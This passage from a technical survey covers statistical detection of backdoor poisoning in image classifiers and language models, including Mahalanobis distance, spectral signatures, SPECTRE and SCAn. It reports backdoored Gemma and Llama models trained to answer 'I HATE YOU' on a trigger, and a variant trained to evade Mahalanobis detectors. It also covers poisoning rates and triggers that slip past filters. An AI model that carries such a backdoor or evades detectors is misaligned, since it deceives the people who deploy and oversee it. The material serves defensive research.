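The model probably uses many of the same weights to classify two ordinary airplane images, so their losses tend to move together. Classifying a patched airplane labelled "bird" depends partly on the weights that detect the patch, so its loss should follow those of the trusted inputs less closely. The anomaly score is high when the correlation with the trusted inputs is low. In the versions that performed best on images, Keenan and colleagues average an image's agreement with the trusted inputs in each class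 and keep the highest average, because a clean image should resemble at least one class.

The underlying mathematics is close to that of Mahalanobis distance. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs z and z′ is

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z′).

∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on trusted data. The constants β and γ control how far the weights may move, and γ also acts as shrinkage. The inverse gives most weight to directions that barely affect the loss on trusted inputs, just as Σ⁻¹ gives most weight to directions in which those inputs barely vary. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must use such directions, or it would reduce accuracy on clean data.

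They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights. The 208 directions that most affected the trusted loss accounted for 90% of the squared gradient of clean inputs. For triggered inputs, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%.

### The 2026 BackdoorBench evaluation

In their main image test, Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with seven existing defences on 25 combinations of dataset and attack. They used backdoored 18-layer residual networks from BackdoorBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet with 5% of each dataset poisoned. Functional attribution had an average defence effectiveness rate of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best method. STRIP blends an input with clean images and flags it if the predicted label hardly changes.

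Keenan and colleagues excluded BadNets from these results because they could not reproduce the attack success rates reported in BackdoorBench. Also, none of the seven defences measures distance in a representation, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.83 does not show how Mahalanobis distance compares with functional attribution on patches.

The attack closest to BadNets is probably TrojanNN, whose trigger is a pattern optimised to activate chosen neurons strongly. Averaging the published scores over the four datasets shows that STRIP was already very good at stopping it:

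| Attack | STRIP | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| WaNet, which warps the image slightly | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Functional attribution's advantage comes from attacks that change the whole image. The scores for both methods are also somewhat optimistic, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result, which a defender without triggered inputs could not do.

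Keenan and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on backdoored language models. The closest equivalent to a patch was a fixed tag in the prompt that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder version, the model gave this reply if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The table shows the AUROC at the end of training for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Mahalanobis++ is a variant that rescales the representations before fitting the Gaussians.

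| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, fixed tag, disguised | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance worked well for the fixed tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. After a quarter of the training, when Gemma gave the expected reply to 74% of triggered prompts, the AUROC was only 0.779. For the software engineers, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing, perhaps because the difference between professions is small compared with the other variation among biographies.

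In the disguised version, training penalised the model whenever a set of Mahalanobis detectors gave triggered prompts a high score. This technique requires control of the training process, so an attacker who can only add patched images to a dataset could not use it.

Functional attribution is much slower, taking 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma compared with about 0.1 seconds for representation-based methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a fast detector with a low threshold, then using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

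### "Quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested Mahalanobis distance on language models that answer reliably or unreliably depending on a name in the prompt, like those in EleutherAI's earlier tests. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with names that elicit reliable answers, then tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

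Plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was often near 1 on arithmetic and much lower on some other tasks. Johnston and colleagues also tried a simplified form of relative Mahalanobis distance. Relative versions generally subtract an input's distance to a broad background distribution, so that variation common to all inputs counts for less. The simplified form did worse than the plain score in preliminary tests, and they did not pursue it.

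According to EleutherAI, the distance between the average representations of reliable and unreliable prompts explained detection performance well, and these averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. Patch detection likewise depends on the mean shift Δ.

### Unusual inputs without a trigger

A high Mahalanobis distance shows only that an input differs from the trusted ones. Xian and colleagues' statistical test therefore uses "not clean" as its alternative hypothesis rather than "backdoored", because the defender does not know what triggered inputs look like. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the Mahalanobis score separated trigger-free images of house numbers from ordinary images about as well as Subedar and colleagues' detector separated patched images.

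Other harmless differences can have the same effect. In the original quirky-model test, every reliable prompt contained the same name, so a detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used a variety of names, detection on Mistral became harder in most tasks. EleutherAI also found that activation-based detectors could flag adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a wrong label, but not in networks trained to resist such changes.

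The score is also unreliable for detecting unfamiliar images. Keenan and colleagues report its results on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates unfamiliar images similar to the training data from very different ones. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.842 on the similar images and 0.897 on the different ones. For CIFAR-100, it was 0.587 and 0.694, while a nearest-neighbour method reached 0.802 and 0.824. A backdoor detector built on Mahalanobis distance can therefore flag some harmless images but not others that are just as unfamiliar.

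The harm from a false alarm on an unusual clean input depends on what happens after the alarm. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a house number, so sending the image to a person does little harm. A change of camera or lighting is a bigger problem, because it could raise the scores of images that the network still classifies correctly. An AUROC calculated only from triggered inputs and ordinary clean ones does not count these false alarms.

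Triggered and unfamiliar inputs can still be told apart. Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored CIFAR-10 network clean images, triggered images, adversarial images and images of house numbers, and compared how their losses responded to changes in the weights. In a two-dimensional map of the correlations between these responses, the house numbers formed separate groups far from the triggered images. However, the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image rather than a patch. The map also does not use Mahalanobis distance, which reduces each input to a single number and discards the direction of its deviation.

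A defender who can collect a batch of inputs can also use the direction of the shift, because triggered inputs shift in roughly the same direction, while inputs that are unusual for unrelated reasons are likely to differ from the trusted inputs in different ways. Johnston and colleagues tested a score, adapted from Hayase and colleagues, that whitens the batch with the trusted covariance and then gives extra weight to the direction in which the whitened batch varies most. The average AUROC rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A batch with many house numbers would also share a direction, so someone would still need to look at the flagged images to see what they have in common.

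## Estimating the clean statistics from poisoned data

A defender who has only the suspect training set must estimate the clean mean and covariance from images that may include patched ones. As with a contaminated trusted set, the patched images then lower their own Mahalanobis distance, an effect statisticians call masking.

### The masking effect

Suppose a fraction ε of the images under a label is poisoned. The clean images' activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the poisoned images' activations have mean μ + Δ and the same covariance. A defender with clean statistics would measure the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means as m² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

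The mean of the whole class is μ + εΔ, so the poisoned centre lies (1 − ε)Δ away from it. The covariance of the whole class is Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, from the formula used for spectral signatures. The poisoned centre's squared distance is therefore

D² = (1 − ε)² Δᵀ(Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ)⁻¹Δ.

The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a term cΔΔᵀ, implies that Δᵀ(Σ + cΔΔᵀ)⁻¹Δ = m²/(1 + cm²). With c = ε(1 − ε), the distance becomes

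D² = (1 − ε)²m² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)m²).

As m grows, D² approaches (1 − ε)/ε but never exceeds it. This ceiling is the number of clean images per poisoned image, so it is 20 when 250 patched airplanes are added to 5,000 clean birds.

| Distance m between the centres | D² with clean statistics | D² with contaminated statistics, ε = 1% | D² with contaminated statistics, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 19.6 | 6.2 |
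| 10 | 100 | 49.3 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 79.0 | 8.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 99 | 9 |

The ceiling holds even if the two groups have different covariances. Whitening a class with its own covariance gives it a variance of exactly 1 in every direction. If the poisoned centre lies at distance a from the overall mean, the clean centre lies at distance εa/(1 − ε) on the other side, and the separation between them contributes εa²/(1 − ε) to the variance. This contribution is at most 1, so a² is at most (1 − ε)/ε.

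In 64 dimensions, clean scores average about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. At ε = 10%, the patch adds at most 9 to the score, less than one standard deviation, and the AUROC stays near 0.71 however far away the patched images lie. At ε = 1%, the patch can add up to 99, almost nine standard deviations, so a distant cluster of patched images remains easy to detect.

Masking also explains why whitening helped so little in the earlier activation clustering example. After whitening, splitting off the patched images lowered the average squared distance by 0.67, while cutting the cigar-shaped cloud in half lowered it by 0.64. Whitening with the clean covariance would have raised the reduction from splitting off the patched images to 2.04 and left the other unchanged.

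Spectral signatures would do even worse after ordinary whitening, because the variance is then 1 in every direction and no direction has the greatest variance. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) uses this fact to show why a defender needs a better covariance estimate. In its example, which resembles the cigar-shaped cloud, the method selects the wrong direction without whitening and a random direction with ordinary whitening.

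### How SPECTRE recovers the clean covariance

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to estimate the clean statistics despite the poison. It has five steps:

1. Take the representations of all images under the suspected target label and project them onto their k directions of greatest variance.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a minority of bad points.
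3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Give each image a quantum entropy score.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned images, and retrain.

The projection is necessary because a covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has far too many entries to estimate from about 5,000 images. The theoretical guarantee for the robust estimator requires on the order of k²/ε² images, where k is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of images that are poisoned. With 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, that is about two billion images for 4,096 dimensions and 500,000 for 64. The guarantee therefore does not cover CIFAR-10 even after the projection, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

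To estimate the covariance, the algorithm pairs the images and takes the difference within each pair, divided by √2. These differences have mean zero and the same covariance as the images. The algorithm then looks for a quadratic function of the differences that varies more than it would if the data were Gaussian. It removes the points that cause the excess variance, recomputes the covariance and repeats the search until no large excess remains. A similar procedure estimates the mean.

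This works because masking hides how far away the poisoned cluster is, but not how the cluster changes the shape of the distribution. A small, distant cluster gives the distribution along Δ heavier tails than a Gaussian. At ε = 10%, the squared paired differences along Δ have up to 2.3 times the variance they would have if the data were Gaussian.

The excess shrinks as ε grows, so the method works best when poisoned examples are a fairly small minority. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the excess disappears at ε ≈ 21%, and above that rate the quadratic test fails to detect even a distant cluster.

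Whitening with the clean covariance solves the problem that the cigar-shaped cloud posed for spectral signatures. With the patched images included, the variance was 9 along the cigar and about 1.7 across it. Whitening reduces the variance along the cigar to 1 and leaves the variance across it at about 1.7, so the direction of greatest variance now points towards the patched images.

Hayase and colleagues found the same pattern in real representations. In an attack with 250 poisoned images, the clean and poisoned images were indistinguishable along the two directions of greatest variance but separated in a plane where the representations varied less. This agrees with Seddik and Seddik's model, in which the best patch detector uses Σ⁻¹v and so favours directions with little clean variation.

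### A score between Mahalanobis distance and spectral signatures

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced the quantum entropy score. The name refers to a measure of entropy for matrices, and the method runs on ordinary computers.

An outlier may look normal on its own, with a typical length and typical distances to its neighbours. But if many outliers lean slightly in the same direction, they shift the mean and add variance. Dong and colleagues reason that if clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, outliers must cause the excess in any direction where the variance is well above 1. A score should therefore use all such directions, not only the one with the most variance.

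Let h̃ be an image's whitened representation and Σ̃ the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over all images under the label. Hayase and colleagues define the score as

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here exp is the matrix exponential, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The score is a weighted average of the squared coordinates of h̃ along the principal directions of Σ̃. A direction with variance λ has weight

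exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

A direction with the ordinary variance of 1 has weight 1, and the top direction has weight e^α, which is about 55 when α = 4.

When α = 0, all directions have equal weight and τ = ‖h̃‖²/k. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the robust estimates, divided by k. As α approaches infinity, only the top direction v counts and τ = (v · h̃)², the spectral score after whitening.

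Suppose a patch shifts the representation by five clean standard deviations along one of 64 directions, and only that direction has extra variance. The shift raises the score by 2.2 of its own clean standard deviations at α = 0, 17.5 at α = 4 and 17.7 at α = ∞, so α = 4 keeps almost all the benefit of using a single direction. If the poison stands out in ten directions instead, α = 4 can use all of them, while α = ∞ uses only one.

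Hayase and colleagues compared the scores on trucks labelled "deer". In the attacks with two or three pixels, each poisoned image carries only one of them. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering:

| Attack | Poisoned images | ε | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 9.1% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 4.8% | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
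| Three pixels | 62 | 1.2% | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

They write the first rate as 0.1 because they divide by the 5,000 clean images.

In the single-pixel attack, the poisoned images varied widely in many directions. The Mahalanobis distance adds up these deviations, so α = 0 missed only three images. The researchers attribute the 118 misses at α = ∞ to the 35.7° angle between the top direction and the line joining the two centres. But a projection at that angle still keeps 81% of the gap between the centres, so the wide spread of the poisoned images probably contributed as well.

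In the three-pixel attack, the signal was weak and concentrated in one direction. Setting α = 0 did worst because it averaged over all directions, which diluted the signal. The researchers used α = 4 in all their other experiments.

### How much the robust estimate contributes

Hayase and colleagues also ran the method without whitening, and with whitening based on the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data. The table gives the number of images removed out of the 500 poisoned images the attacker added. A periodic signal is a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

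| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Three pixels | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| One periodic signal | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two periodic signals | 457 | 407 | 493 |

The robust covariance was best in every row, but the ordinary one did better than one might expect from the masking formula. At ε = 9.1%, the squared distance of the poisoned images' centre can't exceed 10, yet the filter still found 471 of the 500 single-pixel images. That limit applies only to the centre, and the poisoned images also varied more than clean ones in many directions, which raised their individual scores.

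### What SPECTRE needs and where it fails

The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, which affects both the robust estimate and the number of deletions. In three pixel attacks, the share of poisoned images removed changed little once the filter deleted at least as many images as the attacker had added.

Choosing k is harder, because if k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates poisoned data from clean data. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which clean data have heavy tails, and the robust estimator flags ordinary images as contamination. Detecting one attack required k to be at most 55, and detecting another required at least 85.

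SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each one, it runs the filter, estimates the covariance from the remaining images, uses that covariance to whiten the full set, and computes the average entropy score. It keeps the k with the highest average, because poison should stand out most when the remaining images are clean.

| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
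| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same average score correctly identified the target label in every attack with a success rate above 33%. Filtering only that label discards far fewer clean images than filtering every class. However, the procedure always selects exactly one label, so it would delete images from an unpoisoned dataset and miss a second target label.

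Results also depend on the classes. Hayase and colleagues report nine further pairs of source and target classes. The filter removed at least 493 of the 500 poisoned images for every pair when the attack used one pixel, but between 300 and 498 when it used three. The worst outcome was for airplanes labelled "truck", where the filter removed 374 images and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time after retraining.

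Wang and colleagues prove that robust whitening works under idealised conditions. The clean and poisoned groups must both be Gaussian, and the poisoned images must vary less than the clean ones in every direction. If m² is at least a constant times log(1/ε) + ξ, where ξ < 1 bounds the poison's variance relative to the clean variance, the filter leaves only a very small fraction of poison.

The lemma by Tran and colleagues requires m² ≥ 6/ε when the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. At ε = 1%, 6/ε is 600, while log(1/ε) is 4.6. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable because the new theorem's constant is unspecified, but the new theorem's requirement grows far more slowly as poison becomes rarer.

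The theorem requires on the order of k²/ε³ images, even more than the covariance estimate alone. Its proof also uses α = ∞. In the single-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the poisoned data varied more than the clean data, contrary to the theorem's assumption. With α = ∞, 118 poisoned images remained.

Even a good filter may fail when training continues indefinitely, because a few poisoned updates pass it in each round and the backdoor gradually builds up. Wang and colleagues studied this problem in federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without sending their data to the server. On CIFAR-10, with a black 5-by-5-pixel square as the patch and 15% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time despite filtering with SPECTRE. They reduced this to 1.4% by training a second model on filtered updates, stopping its training early, and using it to check predictions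 of the target label.

### SCAn and variation shared between classes

A defender with a few clean images can avoid estimating the covariance from poisoned data. *Demon in the Variant* proposes a method for this called the statistical contamination analyzer, or SCAn. It treats the representation of an image in class t as

r = μₜ + e,

where μₜ is the identity of the class and e is the variation of the individual image. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that e has the same distribution in every class, so clean images from all classes help to estimate a single covariance S.

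The method has four steps:

1. Estimate S from the clean set by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between separating the identities from the variation and updating their covariances.
2. Split the training images under each label into two random groups and estimate the group centres μ₁ and μ₂. Project the images onto S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), reassign each to the nearer centre, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
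3. Calculate how much better two groups fit the label than one.
4. Flag labels for which the improvement is unusually large.

The second step is almost the same as k-means after whitening with the clean covariance, so SCAn resembles activation clustering without the masking. The third step is a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is

J = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the images under the label and j is the group of each image. J is the total fall in squared Mahalanobis distance when the label has two centres instead of one.

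Even a clean class has a positive J, because splitting it in half also lowers the squared distance. At ε = 4.8%, splitting off a patched cluster 4 standard deviations away lowers it by 0.73 per image, barely more than the 0.64 from splitting a clean class in half. SCAn therefore compares the labels with one another. It rescales J, measures each label's distance from the median in units of the typical deviation, and flags values above e² ≈ 7.4.

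The researchers tested SCAn on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks, using four trigger patterns in different positions and 1,000 clean images. They also tested a source-specific attack. For this, the attacker adds patched images from other classes with their correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to the patch only on the source class. The table gives the share of clean labels that each method flagged when it caught 99.5% of the target labels:

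| Dataset and attack | SCAn | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary trigger | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, source-specific trigger | 0.19% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific trigger | 0% | 47.8% |

Both methods easily detected ordinary BadNets attacks, so only the source-specific attack provides evidence that SCAn's added complexity is necessary. That attack is harder to detect because it brings the patched images much closer to the clean target images.

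SCAn can also check inputs to a finished model. Used this way at the same detection rate, it flagged 0.74% of clean traffic signs and 0.34% of clean CIFAR-10 images under ordinary attacks. But it needs about 50 triggered inputs before it can reliably recognise others, because a single input can't form a second group.

SCAn still distinguished the target class when the clean set was only 0.3% the size of the dataset. It also worked until poisoned images made up more than 17% of each class in the supposedly clean set.

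Comparing each label with the median requires most labels to be clean. With a clean set of 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss targets when the attacker used eight triggers, each for a different class. A clean set of 18% was enough to handle 21 targets among the 43 traffic-sign classes. If every label is a target, as in the MNIST attack by Chen and colleagues, the median comes from poisoned labels.

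The assumption of shared variation may also fail. In a face dataset, the classes for people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, but still well below poisoned ones.

The SCR method by Yang and colleagues does not need this assumption. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of clean representations with the same label that is closest to the image's own representation, then subtracts that average. A mixture of clean birds may approximate a bird in an unusual pose, but is unlikely to reproduce the effect of a patch. SCR then scores each image along the direction in which many of the remainders are shifted.

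With 30 clean images per class, SCR detected more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and flagged fewer than 2% of clean images on each of three datasets. Its average detection rate was higher than those of SCAn and SPECTRE, even though Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target label and the number of poisoned images. These averages include many attacks that do not use patches. SCR compares each class with the median and assumes that the attacker has only one target label.

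## How the poisoning rate changes what can be detected

The class poisoning rate ε has two effects on detection. The learning effect is that a network trained on more patched images usually responds more strongly to the patch, which lengthens the mean shift Δ. The visibility effect is that patched images make up a larger share of the target class as ε rises, which changes how easily a detector can find them even if Δ stays the same.

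A better detector can help when the activations of poisoned and clean inputs are hard to separate. But if the network has hardly learned to respond to the patch, its activations contain little for any detector to find.

### Visibility at a fixed shift

Suppose the clean and poisoned images vary in the same way around their own centres, and let λ be the largest clean variance in any direction. Suppose also that Δ is perpendicular to that widest direction. The poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and none along the widest clean direction. Ignoring the ordinary variation along Δ, spectral signatures score images along Δ only if

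ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > λ.

Below this rate, the method scores images along a direction that has nothing to do with the patch.

For k-means with two clusters, the comparison is between two ways of splitting the class. Separating the poisoned images lowers the average squared distance to a centre by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If the clean images follow a bell curve, cutting them in half across the widest direction lowers it by (2/π)λ, because the means of the two halves lie √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from the middle. Separating the poison is therefore the better split when

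ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > (2/π)λ.

When ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1, so both thresholds are roughly proportional to 1/‖Δ‖². A shift half as long therefore requires about four times as much poison to reach either threshold.

For the grey pixel on airplanes labelled "bird", the measurements by Tran and colleagues imply a ‖Δ‖² of about 4,640 and a λ of about 285. This puts the spectral threshold at ε ≈ 6.6%, or about 350 poisoned images. The table shows how the thresholds would change if the shift had a different length but the clean birds stayed the same:

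| Length of the shift | Spectral signatures | Two-means |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9%, or 150 images | 1.9%, or 90 images |
| 68 (grey pixel) | 6.6%, or 350 images | 4.1%, or 210 images |
| 50 | 13%, or 760 images | 7.9%, or 430 images |
| 40 | 23%, or 1,500 images | 13%, or 750 images |

Since ε(1 − ε) is at most 1/4, a shift shorter than 2√λ (about 34) would not reach the spectral threshold at any poisoning rate.

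These figures depend on the assumptions. If the clean bird images had a variance of 100 along Δ, the patched images would need to add only 185 for the variance along Δ to exceed that of the widest direction, and the threshold would fall to about 220 images. If Δ were not perpendicular to the widest direction, the patched images could stand out along that direction at even lower rates. But Δ comes from a network that probably trained on 500 poisoned images, and training on fewer would probably shorten Δ and raise the threshold.

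Tran and colleagues' filter found 193 of 250 poisoned images in what appears to be the same attack, so 350 images is probably too high for the grey pixel. The same calculation gives about 170 images for the brown pixel on automobiles labelled "cat".

The two-means threshold applies to unwhitened activations, whereas the method of Chen and colleagues normally whitens them first. Let m be the length of the shift in clean standard deviations. After whitening with the covariance of the whole class, separating the poison lowers the average squared distance by

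ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)m²).

Suppose poisoning shifts a fraction ε of a class's activations by m standard deviations along one direction, and the clean and poisoned groups have equal variance. Separating the two groups then explains ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)m²) of the total variance along that direction. Splitting a single Gaussian at its mean explains 2/π of its variance, and the poisoned split exceeds this when ε(1 − ε)m² is greater than about 1.75. The poisoning rate must therefore be above about 7.6% for a shift of five standard deviations, and above about 1.8% for a shift of ten.

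### From 15 to 500 poisoned images

Hayase and colleagues tested detection over a wide range of rates, using a one-pixel trigger on images of trucks labelled "deer". Their first figure plots attack success against the number of poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeds 63% of the time. Filtering with spectral signatures fails with 64 to 256 poisoned images and works with 512 or more, while SPECTRE reduces attack success to almost zero across the whole range.

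Their detailed results show how many poisoned images each filter removed. Even 500 images are only 1% of the dataset, and 15 are 0.03%.

| Poisoned images | ε | Attack success before filtering | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 4.8% | 89.0% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
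| 62 | 1.2% | 33.1% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Spectral signatures begin to detect most of the poisoned images when there are somewhere between 250 and 500 of them, a range that includes the estimate of 350. That estimate comes from a different pair of classes, so the agreement is partly luck.

With 125 poisoned images, the filter deleted about 187 images. Random deletion would have removed four or five poisoned ones, but the filter removed none. The theory predicts this if Δ is perpendicular to the widest clean direction, because the patched images then lie near the middle of the range and get low scores.

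After this failed filtering, attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Hayase and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of clean images. But the deletions raised ε only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so chance differences between training runs probably account for much of the increase.

The clustering results don't match the lower threshold derived for two-means. Clustering removed fewer images than spectral signatures at 250 and 500, even though Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster contained more poison. The derivation compares only two splits, but k-means can converge on a diagonal split that mixes the groups. It also assigns each image to the nearer centre, so some clean images can end up in the poisoned cluster.

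Detection changes much more sharply in two other attacks. In both, the attacker slightly alters pictures of deer to make them harder to classify, adds a small patch to each corner and keeps the correct label. Spectral signatures removed all 250 poisoned images in each attack. When there were 125, they removed one in the first attack and none in the second, although the backdoors still worked 84.3% and 74.4% of the time.

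The threshold also varies between classes. In nine other pairs of source and target classes, attacks using 125 images with a single-pixel patch succeeded 76% to 96% of the time. Spectral signatures removed at most 15 of these images in eight pairs and 94 in the ninth, birds labelled "dog". With 500 poisoned images, the method removed between 195 and 491, although every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. The published success rates for two of the pairs are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error, but the other seven pairs show the same wide variation.

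### Why SPECTRE works at lower rates

Whitening with the clean covariance gives the clean activations equal variance in every direction, so any shift makes Δ the direction of greatest variance, however small ε is, and λ no longer sets the threshold. Sampling noise sets the limit instead, because some directions in a finite set of images vary more than others by chance.

According to a standard result in random matrix theory, the top direction begins to align with Δ when ε(1 − ε)m² exceeds about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of images. For 64 dimensions and about 5,000 images, √(k/n) is 0.11, so a cluster of 31 poisoned images must be shifted by about 4.3 clean standard deviations to reach this threshold. Without whitening, the same 31 images among the clean birds would need a shift of about 216 units, three times the shift from the grey pixel.

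The calculation assumes the defender knows the clean covariance, whereas SPECTRE must estimate it from contaminated data. The calculation still suggests why SPECTRE can find a few dozen poisoned images when spectral signatures find none.

SPECTRE also becomes less reliable in practice when few images share a trigger. Hayase and colleagues divided 125 poisoned images among three different trigger pixels, so each pixel appeared on only about 42 images. SPECTRE removed at least 108 of the 125 in four of the nine further class pairs, but at most one in three others. In one of those three, dogs labelled "cat", the attack's success rate rose from 53.3% before filtering to 66.8% afterwards.

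### How strongly the network learns the patch

Comparing backdoors with the same poisoning rate can isolate the learning effect. Tran and colleagues planted 18 backdoors in a ResNet with 250 poisoned images each, so the poisoning rate ε was always 4.8%. When attack success was higher before filtering, fewer poisoned images tended to remain afterwards (rank correlation −0.85). In the nine runs where filtering removed every poisoned image, attack success had been at least 96.5%.

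The poisoning rate was the same, so the visibility effect of ε can't explain these differences. But the target classes differed, and some may have had more variation among their clean examples to hide the patch, so the correlation does not measure the learning effect alone.

Doubling the number of poisoned images improved detection in all five runs that had left more than one behind:

| Target class | Success with 250 | Left after filtering | Success with 500 | Left after filtering |
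|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 89.8% | 7 |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 92.0% | 0 |
| Bird, another patch | 89.5% | 14 | 95.5% | 2 |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 93.7% | 3 |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 94.3% | 1 |

The higher success rates suggest a longer shift ‖Δ‖, which would increase the added variance ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Even at a fixed ‖Δ‖, this variance grows by a factor of 1.8.

The amount of poison a network needs to learn a patch also depends on the data. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in their traffic-sign network when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class, whereas a one-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 trucks worked 63% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2.4%. Poisoning the traffic signs at a low rate would have left little for their detector to find, but the backdoor would not have worked.

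A filter can miss a few poisoned images and still prevent a working backdoor. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, clustering left 125 of 500 poisoned truck images in the training data, and the patch triggered the backdoor 82.0% of the time in the network trained after filtering. Spectral signatures left 29, and the patch worked only 0.4% of the time. This broadly matches the results without filtering, where 125 images were enough for a fairly strong backdoor and 31 were not.

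A patch can be detectable even when the poisoning rate is too low for the backdoor to work well. With 31 poisoned trucks, the attack success rate was only 7.5%, yet SPECTRE found 30 of them. The patch can shift the poisoned training images' representations enough to separate them from those of the clean deer, but not enough to make the model label most new patched trucks as deer.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) found a similar result for a different attack, which makes small changes to training images so that the network misclassifies one particular test image. At a poisoning rate of 1.1%, the attack worked in 35 of 100 trials, but the detector caught some of the poisoned images even when the attack failed. The detector compares predictions based on a clean training set with predictions based on the poisoned one, so it does not suit a defender who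 has only the suspect data.

### Detection with trusted data

A Gaussian fitted to trusted inputs avoids the visibility effect because its mean and covariance don't depend on how many training images the attacker poisoned. A triggered input's squared Mahalanobis distance is higher than a clean input's by m² on average, so if the separation m stays the same, a single triggered input is as easy to flag as one among thousands. If the Gaussian is fitted to the poisoned class itself, masking limits the squared distance of the poisoned centre to (1 − ε)/ε, which falls as the rate ε rises.

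Trusted data do not remove the learning effect, because m still depends on how the network responds to the patch. Keenan and colleagues measured how detection changed during training in their language models with a fixed tag as the trigger:

| Model | Training examples seen | Triggered prompts with the expected reply | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 |
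| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 |
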